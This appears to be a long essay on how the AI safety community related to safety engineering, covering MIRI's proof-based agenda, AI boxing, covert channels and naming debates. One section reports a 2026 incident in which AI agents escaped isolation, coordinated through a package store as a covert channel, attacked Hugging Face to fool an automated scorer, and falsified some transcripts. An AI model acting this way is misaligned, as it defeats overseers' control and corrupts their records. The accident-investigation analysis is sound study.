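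A review panel reported in 1978 that the study's method was sound but that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimate, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total, so if the estimate was right, the chance of such an accident by that point was a few per cent.

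The study was better at identifying what to worry about. It had found that small leaks and operators' errors contributed heavily to the risk, at a time when regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island combined a small leak with operators' errors, so the study had correctly identified the sort of accident to expect before there was one to investigate.

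Kroll and colleagues object that engineers using this style of calculation multiply the supposedly low failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and ignore the risk, even though poor maintenance can make every part less reliable than its manufacturer promised. This is a reason to trust the figure less, but it does not weaken the case that engineers can study an accident before it happens.

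Some methods use no numbers. In the 1960s, engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study. Before a plant is built, a team can go through the drawings pipe by pipe and apply words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure and temperature in each. "Reverse flow" in a particular pipe might mean that acid runs back into a storage tank. The team asks what could cause that, what would follow, and what in the design would stop it.

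Yudkowsky's chapter contains an example of successful preparation for a first attempt, though he used it to show how suddenly a chain reaction can take off. In 1942 Enrico Fermi, with no reactor accidents to learn from, built the first nuclear reactor from layers of graphite and uranium under a stadium stand at the University of Chicago. He calculated that it would sustain a reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers. His team controlled it with neutron-absorbing rods, and during the morning's test an automatic emergency rod dropped in before the reaction had become self-sustaining. Fermi sent everyone to lunch and finished the experiment in the afternoon.

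But Fermi knew what his reactor was made of and could measure how the neutrons multiplied as it grew. Rasmussen's team had service records for its pumps, and ICI's engineers had drawings. In 2002 nobody had a design for an advanced AI, let alone a list of its parts or their failure rates, so any probabilities in a fault tree would have been guesses. MIRI admitted in 2014 that it knew very little about how such a system would be built.

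This difference is a good reason not to attempt a reactor-style calculation, but a study like ICI's needs no failure rates. Bostrom had described a microscopic robot in enough detail to say how to make it safe, and an analyst could have described an AI project in the same way, with programmers, a test environment, a connection to the outside world, and someone with authority to stop the work. A team could then have asked the kind of questions ICI asked about each part. Some writers did study one element of this, "AI boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel.

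### Covert channels

In 2014, MIRI responded to the objection that nobody can usefully work on the safety of a machine that is still decades away. It argued that researchers had successfully studied covert channels decades before anyone saw one in use. A covert channel lets two programs pass information through a part of a computer not meant for communication. For example, one program might repeatedly lock and unlock a file that a second program cannot read. The second program can still tell whether the file is locked, so the pattern can carry a coded message.

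The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem of covert channels in 1973, and the American government later required makers of its most secure computers to search their designs for them. MIRI's claim about timing needs some caution, because a covert channel that works well goes unnoticed. MIRI also referred readers to Muehlhauser's interview with Roger Schell, who had worked on computer security for the US Air Force, for other successes and for reasons why such long-term work is rare.

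Covert channels are a topic in computer security, not safety science. An engineer can treat a pump's failures as chance and count them, because no one is choosing when they happen. Security researchers instead assume an intelligent opponent who will look for the weakest point. That assumption fits an AI that may deceive its makers, which helps explain why MIRI looked to this older field for a model. But the researchers who analysed covert channels could list a computer's shared files, memory and processors and check them one by one, while MIRI had no such system to examine.

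### The incidents of 2026

AI systems can now cause serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI and grew out of a research centre founded by Christiano, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked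 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that OpenAI had provided only for installing programs, which made the store a covert channel. MIRI had used covert channels as its example of a danger that researchers had studied in advance, and twelve years later one was part of an AI incident. A routine search for resources shared by supposedly isolated programs would have found the store.

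The agents used the store so heavily that it broke down. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI investigated and locked the store down without grasping the scale of what was happening. The company later admitted that early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' hacking went unrecognised for two months, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents. Defective tasks, a shared store and a misread warning would fit easily into Reason's picture of holes lining up.

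The investigation fell well short of an air crash investigation. OpenAI set its scope, which centred on a single week, and could remove non-public information from the published account. The three investigators spent six days on site. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. Aviation deals with that problem by giving accident investigators legal powers and protecting people who voluntarily report near misses.

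Calls for something similar now come from within the AI safety community. On Less Wrong, the blog through which MIRI had once recruited, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR has proposed independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions these would cover, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR's president raised the subject with a subcommittee on disaster management in September 2026 (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate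 on AI agent incidents*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. Federal law has no equivalent requirement. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he could not know whether the OpenAI incident was unprecedented because reporting was voluntary.

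The Californian law covers only some near misses. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth is a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, which counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The United crew's narrow escape in 1974 harmed nobody, so an AI reporting system that mainly collected reports of harm would miss an equivalent event.

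### Whether near misses reveal anything about the feared catastrophe

The agents in July did not follow the plan Bostrom described. They misbehaved while people could still stop them, left a huge record and made little effort to hide from human investigators. People can therefore learn from such incidents that current systems will cooperate against their instructions and tamper with records, which early writers could only predict. Investigators can also count how often a monitor misses an attack or how many agents refuse to join one, which gives them some of what Rasmussen had and Yudkowsky lacked.

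However, such counts go out of date quickly. A pump installed today will fail in much the same way in twenty years, but AI companies replace their models within months. A failure rate from July 2026 may not apply to the next model, and the rate may change most for the most important abilities.

The evidence is also less secure than aircraft wreckage. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people read the same records. There were too many for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI models to analyse them. Wijk told The Indian Express that these models were "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. The investigators therefore had to guard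 against being misled, even though nobody had staged a malfunction to deceive them in the way Bostrom had imagined.

AI investigators have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can run a model again under altered conditions, thousands of times if they have the money, and see whether it behaves worse when the stakes are higher or when it seems to be unobserved. METR's list of questions includes whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a crash investigator can seldom test directly. These tests still prove less if a model recognises the experiment and behaves well because of it.

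A fall in incidents will be the hardest evidence to interpret. After the TWA crash, fewer airliners flying into high ground meant that the new rules and alarms were working, because mountains do not change in response to alarms. OpenAI has promised stricter isolation and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. If it then reports fewer incidents, its agents may have become better behaved or better at avoiding the monitor.

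## Strategy talks and definitions: separating existential risk from ordinary safety

Muehlhauser's remark that nobody could repeatedly test a self-improving AI and switch it off comes from a conversation on 21 January 2014 about how MIRI should describe its work to other scientists. He was speaking with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who was then a doctoral student at Stanford. MIRI's published summary (2014) paraphrases both men. Steinhardt thought the safety of autonomous systems was very important but did not share all of MIRI's beliefs. Two years later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

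### "Trustworthy autonomous programs"

Steinhardt advised MIRI to start with badly engineered systems and the harm they do. People rely more and more on machines that act on their own, so somebody has to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. A listener can accept this without believing anything about superintelligence. By contrast, one of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website was the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, and he disagreed with it. He also thought MIRI would attract more researchers if it offered a well-defined next problem and a way to measure progress, because researchers work on what they can evaluate.

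Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people he did not name disliked the framing because they expected it to draw researchers into work that was "barely valuable at all". He thought it was worthwhile. It might nudge people towards program synthesis, in which a computer writes code to meet a specification, though that field already received far more investment than MIRI's field.

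Muehlhauser had some sympathy with the objectors, partly because of MIRI's workshops. Mathematicians there who treated MIRI's questions as interesting puzzles could spend all day on something that sounded relevant to MIRI but had no discernible use. Most of the new results had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the answer. He also thought that making a self-driving car very safe was a different kind of problem from making a self-improving AI safe, because engineers can keep testing and adjusting the car.

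Steinhardt preferred a sliding scale, from existing systems to those a few decades ahead, because it would turn one very hard problem into a series of problems of increasing difficulty. He conceded that methods that worked on the easy problems might help little with the hard ones. Muehlhauser expected this to happen often, but he also gave an example that supported Steinhardt's view. Gerwin Klein's team had proved the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, but not of the software around it. Muehlhauser could imagine an AI with a larger core that engineers had verified in the same way.

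Near the end he admitted that the broader framing would persuade most researchers more easily, but he doubted that it would get them to work on "things that Eliezer thinks are useful". Steinhardt did not expect decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, to matter for AI safety at all.

Protecting its status or income doesn't explain why MIRI didn't take Steinhardt's advice to use a broader framing. The broader framing was more respectable, and Steinhardt pointed out that DARPA funded a sizable share of computer science and cared a lot about the risks of technology. MIRI lost listeners by keeping the narrower framing, but it retained some control over what its recruits worked on, which fits Gieryn's observation that groups also draw boundaries to protect their independence.

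Neither man mentioned accident research, hazard analysis or human factors. Muehlhauser came closest when he remarked on the usual argument for formally verifying safety-critical systems. The people MIRI risked attracting were program analysts and other computer scientists, so the conversation is weak evidence that anyone decided to keep safety engineers out. The source is also a paraphrase that MIRI itself released, and the objectors' reasons appear only in one sentence of Muehlhauser's.

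### Borrowing the name of safety engineering

Others in the community had already adopted the older discipline's name. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". Artificial general intelligence means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, and the article appeared in *Topoi*, a philosophy journal.

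Their rival was machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral rules. They complained that most papers in that field merely argued about which school of ethics to install, and that its rapid growth had brought no real progress. They wanted applied science and engineering alongside the philosophy, with specialist journals and conferences. This meets Gieryn's test for boundary work much better than Muehlhauser's conversation does, because they named a competitor, described it unfavourably and asked for resources. But the competitor was a branch of philosophy. They presented their own side as the practical one, as Tyndall did when he faced the clergy.

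The article hardly mentions engineers who already worked on safety. Its 84 references include Hobbes's *Leviathan*, the Unabomber's manifesto and a paper on Jewish ethics and robotics, but no work on accidents, hazard analysis or human factors. The closest are the 1975 statement by biologists on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, and a few papers by the computer scientist Diana Gordon (later Diana Spears) on checking that software agents still behave properly after learning something new. Yampolskiy and Fox gave an open-ended list of the specialists the field needed, naming only decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists.

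Yampolskiy and Fox's main proposal also conflicts with the older field's practice. Leveson relies on constraints to keep a system out of hazardous states. Yampolskiy and Fox, like Muehlhauser, thought a superintelligence would get around such constraints. They concluded that it needed goals that would make it cooperate, and that it had to keep those goals through thousands of generations of redesigning itself. Ideally, each generation would prove that the next was safe.

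They did accept constraints as a stopgap, and here they came close to ordinary hazard control. In one example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks a confined AI which to try first. The AI can reply with only a single bit for each option, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would waste three years at most. A panel of "trained AI safety engineers" would approve each question in advance. They limited what the machine could output and worked out the worst that a bad output could do, as a chemical engineer might with a valve. They took the idea from computer security, where Yampolskiy had worked.

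MIRI's August 2014 post, "Groundwork for AGI safety engineering", drew on more of the engineering literature. It presented AGI as an extreme case of difficulties that engineers already had with adaptive software, such as the programs that steer a Mars rover nobody can pilot from Earth. It quoted a claim from a paper on Air Force flight systems that full testing of autonomous machines was becoming impossible. It also cited a survey of methods for checking AI software and a paper by Rushby on the logic of safety cases. The reference list includes nothing by Perrow, Reason or Leveson, and no human factors research.

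By 2014 at least one person at MIRI was reading about safety assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is safe. The rest of the community probably was not. The Less Wrong version of *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* opens with an author's note saying that the discussion of checking methods was probably the only part regular readers would find new.

MIRI first argued that AGI was an extreme case of familiar problems, then called it "a fundamentally new kind of safety challenge", mainly because it might deceive its inspectors. MIRI divided the possible research into extending existing tools for checking that a system meets its specification and working out what an AGI's specification should be. It mostly chose to work on the specification, partly because the relevant mathematics looked "much less crowded".

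The first description of AGI made the problem credible to people who knew about rovers and aircraft, and the second explained why MIRI would be working on something else. As with Tyndall, using both need not have been insincere, since a problem can be partly familiar and partly new. MIRI also had reasons besides status to want a problem that few others were working on. A small institute achieves more on such a problem, and Steinhardt, who had no stake in MIRI's agenda, agreed that writing requirements that capture what people actually want was hard and neglected.

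*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) later collected reported failures of AI systems and recommended that AI safety borrow ideas from another neighbouring field, cybersecurity. (The co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) The paper rated failures of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, as no more critical than security breaches, but treated failures of general AI as fundamentally different. Yampolskiy distinguished sharply between the two kinds of AI but still collected accidents.

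### From friendly AI to existential safety

Yudkowsky called the goal "friendly AI", and MIRI still used that term in a draft research agenda on 23 October 2014. By 20 November, MIRI had changed it to "aligned AI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who gave these dates in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, remembered Russell suggesting the word. MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. When asked at an event, Russell said he had not coined the name.

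"AI safety" became the public name at about the same time. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-standing member of the community, says people adopted the term around 2015 to try to make work on existential risk legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites the 2016 "Concrete Problems" paper as an example. Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded but also diluted the term. When he became a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

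Krueger dates the phrase slightly too late. Yampolskiy had put "artificial intelligence safety engineering" in the title of a conference paper in 2011, and Steinhardt and Muehlhauser both used "AI safety" in January 2014. The change around 2015 was probably in how widely people used the phrase and how much it covered. Krueger is also recalling other people's motives years later, but his account closely matches the advice of Steinhardt, who had recommended the respectable framing because it would bring in academics.

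If Krueger is right, the community first sought status by making the boundary between existential risk and ordinary safety less visible. The broader label covered both superintelligence and self-driving cars, a subject on which safety engineers had a great deal to offer, but that did not mean anyone would read their work. Krueger also remembers the label "short-term safety", which combined car crashes with research on fairness and accountability, although hardly anyone worked on both.

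Some members then wanted a narrower term again. According to a chronology in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a Less Wrong discussion, Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016 but later renamed his blog *AI Alignment*, and the term took off in 2018 with a newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, in July. The person who started the discussion understood that people chose "alignment" to separate existential risk from the other ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to cover, but had heard this only from people close to Less Wrong. An economist who taught the subject to undergraduates replied that "AI safety" was far clearer to newcomers.

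Yudkowsky objected to the word "safety" for a different reason on Arbital. He thought it made good behaviour sound like an addition to the machine, when it should be part of the machine's basic design. He wrote that there was no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that do not fall down. Leveson would agree that designers should not leave safety until last. But the aerospace engineers who created system safety in the 1950s found that they needed a separate discipline, because a missile could be dangerous even if each team had built its own part well.

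In June 2020 Krueger helped to separate existential risk from ordinary safety again, this time under the name "existential safety". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions for whether they might help prevent human extinction. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They suggested this was partly because most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those, and partly because science fiction had popularised the idea first, which put some academics off. Both reasons support Krueger's account of legitimacy, but he co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent evidence.

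In a short section of ARCHES on how "existential safety" relates to ordinary safety, Critch and Krueger held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. A method that makes a self-driving car safer might still help later if it carries over to more powerful systems, but if not, it may do harm by giving people false confidence. They therefore treated which safety methods would carry over as a research question. They also thought present-day ethical problems might be relevant, since a badly governed AI could become dangerous once it affected the whole world.

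This boundary allowed for overlap with present-day safety, which Critch and Krueger called "a feature, not a bug" because they hoped for collaboration. Critics of Muehlhauser's draft had feared that a broader framing would lead researchers into work of almost no value. ARCHES, however, gave researchers a reason to examine existing methods one at a time, and a safety engineer could have answered the paper's question about any of those methods.

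"Alignment" in turn lost its narrow meaning. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could already perform many tasks but did not follow instructions, so companies needed alignment techniques to turn it into a product. Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what they wanted. He complains that this usage often hides the separate question of whether anyone can tell that the AI is trustworthy, which he calls assurance and thinks may be the harder problem. Safety cases exist to answer that question, so a community that named itself after alignment chose a word that leaves out much of what safety engineers do.

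The confusion has lasted. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, written for its students, warns that "AI safety" sounds like preventing accidents with AI, while many researchers mean something narrower.

### The White House workshops of 2016

Computer scientists outside the community also separated existential risk from ordinary safety, but they wanted to discuss only the latter. In 2016 the White House co-hosted five public workshops on AI, and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four of them. *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) describes researcher after researcher who insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues and who did not want to think about superintelligence. When they then described their own research, they raised problems of control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought also mattered for advanced AI.

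Conn worked for an organisation that wanted more attention to long-term risk, and she gave no names or numbers, but other evidence from the workshops supports her account. The workshop closest to the subject took place at Carnegie Mellon University in June. The university's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists among the speakers Richard Mallah, also from the Future of Life Institute, and Dario Amodei, then at Google and first author on "Concrete Problems". So the organisers did not exclude the community. But one attendee who took the long-term risks seriously wrote that the audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft raised superintelligence, and that none of the panel's questions went to Mallah.

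The same attendee recorded what the speakers had to lose. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, feared that a single accident could frighten the public into freezing AI research, and he wanted to keep unintended failures separate from superintelligence. A National Security Council official compared AI to genetically modified crops, which European farmers had largely failed to adopt after a public backlash. These accounts show all the signs of boundary work, since researchers with money and freedom to protect set themselves apart from a particular group whose warnings might alarm the public.

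Amodei sought a position between the two groups. He told Conn's listeners that he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but that researchers should, for now, stick to the kind of systems people were already building. He described a "middle space" between scattered technical papers and visionary thinking about the far future.

The workshops did welcome safety engineers. CPS-VO's *Safety and Control for AI Systems* (2016), the web page for the Carnegie Mellon event, asked how AI researchers, people who apply AI and the "assurance community" could work together. Speakers at the event repeatedly called for hazard analyses of AI systems. In October the government published its conclusions in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A subsection headed "AI Safety Engineering", the name Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed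 four years earlier, urged AI researchers to learn risk management and safety-case writing from the people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges.

The council also judged that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the worries were justified, and that working on present risks was the best preparation for speculative ones. This reasoning applies Steinhardt's sliding scale to public policy. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" and welcomed the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

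The same document that officially recommended using safety engineering also advised policymakers to set existential risk largely aside. Anyone in the community who thought existential risk was the whole point had some reason to suspect that the two recommendations were connected.

### Status or a real difference

The evidence that status and money shaped the boundary is strongest for the computer scientists at the White House workshops, who feared for their funding. The evidence is mixed for the AI safety community. Krueger's account and the preface to ARCHES describe people who wanted academic respect, but broadening the subject was the way to get it. MIRI had a chance to do that in 2014 and hesitated, which lost it some of its audience.

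Several documents suggest that the boundary followed a real difference. Muehlhauser, "Groundwork" and Yampolskiy's 2016 paper all gave technical reasons for treating general AI separately, and two of the three also borrowed from neighbouring fields. People outside the community took the question seriously too. The Carnegie Council held a series of workshops for researchers in machine ethics and value alignment, some of whom worked on AGI and many others on nearer-term systems. The resulting report, *Control and Responsible Innovation*, asked whether near-term work lays foundations for controlling AGI or whether the challenges are "of a totally different order".

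A real difference would justify a separate research programme only for the parts of the problem that differ, so one test of the second reading is whether researchers used the older field's work where the problems were the same. MIRI partly passes, because it used engineers' work on verification and safety cases even while it called AGI new. Yampolskiy and Fox do worse. Their confinement scheme depended on people who guard a machine, decide what to ask it and might let it out. For the danger that an AI would persuade a guard to release it, they cited a page on Yudkowsky's website about an experiment in which a person played the AI. Human factors researchers had no superintelligences to study, but they had spent decades studying how people behave when they must monitor and overrule a machine, and Bainbridge's paper was then 29 years old.

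## Technical agendas: the preference for proof over probability

Yampolskiy and Fox hoped that each generation of a self-improving AI would prove the next one safe, and MIRI turned this hope into a research programme. Its researchers wanted proofs about the part of an AI that rewrites its own code, because a mistake there could carry over into every later version. They did not expect to prove that an AI would never do harm.

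Yudkowsky worried that mistakes would accumulate. To use invented figures, if an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times and each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting its goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. In a 2005 message, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* reproduces, he pointed out that proofs avoid this problem, because a long machine-checked proof is as reliable as a short one if the underlying logic is consistent.

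### What MIRI wanted to prove

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's technical agenda. It argued that even extensive testing was not enough without a formal understanding of what problem an AI should solve and why a particular design would solve it. Because nobody had a design yet, the agenda began with understanding the problem.

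MIRI wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

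Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the weakness of tests with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. Bird and Layzell used a program that evolves circuits by trial and error to try to design an oscillator, which generates a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

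The agenda's most distinctive problem concerns an AI that builds a smarter successor. It cannot check the successor by predicting everything it will do, because then the successor would not be smarter. It might instead reason as follows:

1. My successor acts only after proving that an action is safe.
2. It uses the same logic as I do, so whatever it proves is true.
3. Its actions are therefore safe.

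The second step fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a sufficiently powerful logical system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that trusted all its own proofs would accept that statement for every P, including "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, which would make it useless. An AI that relies on proof can therefore fully trust only successors with a weaker logic than its own. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle" and found partial solutions in simplified models.

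This work looks nothing like hazard analysis, but MIRI had not dismissed the engineers who verify software. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it to the many people already studying it. They cited American and British defence standards to show that engineers use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilots. They thought existing methods could ensure that a military drone obeyed its rules of engagement, but not that an AI acting as a general would run a whole war acceptably.

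### The conversation of October 2013

Three months before Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser on how to present MIRI's work, both men joined Yudkowsky, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, in a longer argument about the work itself. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he kept hearing Steinhardt and Amodei criticise MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

Muehlhauser compared MIRI's approach to sending a probe to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause faults. Steinhardt objected that a Mars probe has an easy environment, since there is not much in space. Amodei then asked whether researchers should respond to a more complicated system by trying harder for proofs or by thinking more statistically. Steinhardt preferred statistics and Yudkowsky preferred proof, though Yudkowsky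 added that existing formal logic suited transistors better than the outside world. He wanted theorems about how the AI reasons, while its beliefs about the world would remain probabilistic.

Their most useful disagreement was about whether an AI's ordinary success shows that it is safe. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would never become powerful. Yudkowsky accepted this for beliefs but not for goals. Events will soon contradict an AI's belief that things fall upwards, but no event will contradict a wrong goal. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world and fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

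This is a good argument against inferring an AI's goals from its competence, but a weaker one for proof, because somebody still has to write down the right goals before anyone can prove that the AI will keep them. Yudkowsky expected the goals to take about 10 per cent of the work, and ensuring that the AI kept following them as it improved itself to take the other 90 per cent.

Karnofsky expected developers to have many chances to test an AI before anyone let it act freely, and thought they could solve the philosophical problems better at that stage. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on a chart. He expected a sudden jump instead. His preference for proof therefore depended partly on his belief that accidents would come too late to teach anything. This means the two explanations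 for the community's distance from safety science are not fully separate.

The plan also required an AI whose programmers understood how it worked. Muehlhauser admitted that the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other methods. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out, Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

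Muehlhauser had reviewed this difficulty in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 blog post that drew heavily on engineers. He reported that they distrusted even highly accurate neural networks in dangerous applications because nobody could show that a network would perform well on every possible input. People could inspect an AI made of logical rules and sometimes prove things about it, but such systems were less widely used.

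Muehlhauser also quoted John Fox (not Yampolskiy's co-author), who worked on AI for medicine. Fox warned that hazard analysis, formal verification, testing and backup systems all rely on designers to foresee the circumstances in which people will use the system. In a footnote on whether better displays could make an AI easier to understand, Muehlhauser mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988 partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear display. MIRI had therefore come across a classic human factors accident by 2013, though while researching a different question.

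### What a proof covers

A program that returns the larger of two numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a tester can try only a small fraction of them. A proof can cover every pair with two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first. Otherwise, it returns the second.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification even when the specification is wrong. Suppose a program is meant to return the larger of two numbers, but its specification says only that the result must be at least as large as both inputs, and omits that it must be one of them. A program that always returns the largest number the computer can store would meet this specification.

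The seL4 kernel, which Muehlhauser had imagined enlarging into the core of an AI, is a much harder example. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) wrote an abstract specification of what seL4 should do and proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always follow it. A proof-checking program verified the steps. The proof rules out kernel crashes and whole classes of common programming errors.

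seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The proof takes for granted that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor are correct, and that the code that starts the kernel has done its job. Other devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing channels, by which one program can learn about another from how long operations take. The developers regard the list as a strength, since people who want to trust the kernel can examine a few stated assumptions rather than thousands of lines of code.

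A proof can rest on a false assumption that goes unnoticed for years. In a well-known programming book, Jon Bentley proved the correctness of a method for finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. Programmers later found that standard versions of it, including one in the Java language, failed on very large lists. To find the middle, the program added two positions and halved the total, but the total could exceed the largest number the computer could store. Bentley's proof was correct for ordinary arithmetic, which has no largest number.

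In October 2013, the month of the conversation with Karnofsky, MIRI acknowledged such limits, using examples from cryptography. Michael Rabin had proved in 1979 that reading messages in his code without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting a chosen message would have a much easier task. Attackers can also break codes by measuring a computer's power consumption, which most security proofs leave out. Some proofs also contain mistakes. In 2009, researchers broke a digital signature scheme whose designers had published a faulty four-page proof of its security two years earlier.

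MIRI concluded that nobody could be certain that they had specified "friendliness" correctly or that their proof contained no errors. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" and expected to verify perhaps only the top control layer of an AI. But MIRI also summed up its position by saying that a friendly AI might work if its developers proved it correct, and that without a proof "it definitely won't work". The post supports the first claim well but offers little support for the second, and elsewhere it describes proof as a useful complement to testing.

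### The case against tests and estimates

Suppose a regulator allows a flight computer one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit, a failure-free test must be long enough that a computer failing at exactly the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. That takes at least ln 20 ÷ λ, or about 3 billion hours, which is some 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand running side by side.

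In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual ways around this problem fail. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first few bugs. But the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet aviation's standard, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

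Another way is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the system safety engineer, tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that a test long enough to rule out rare joint failures would take as long as the original test.

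They thought no experiment could show whether proof or redundancy produced better software at these levels of reliability, so they did not claim that formal verification was better. Engineers, in their view, had to choose on other grounds. Butler made his choice in *Design for Validation*, written with Johnson, which calls for rigorous mathematical validation of computers in civil aircraft. Littlewood also found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that engineers could scientifically justify only fairly modest claims of reliability.

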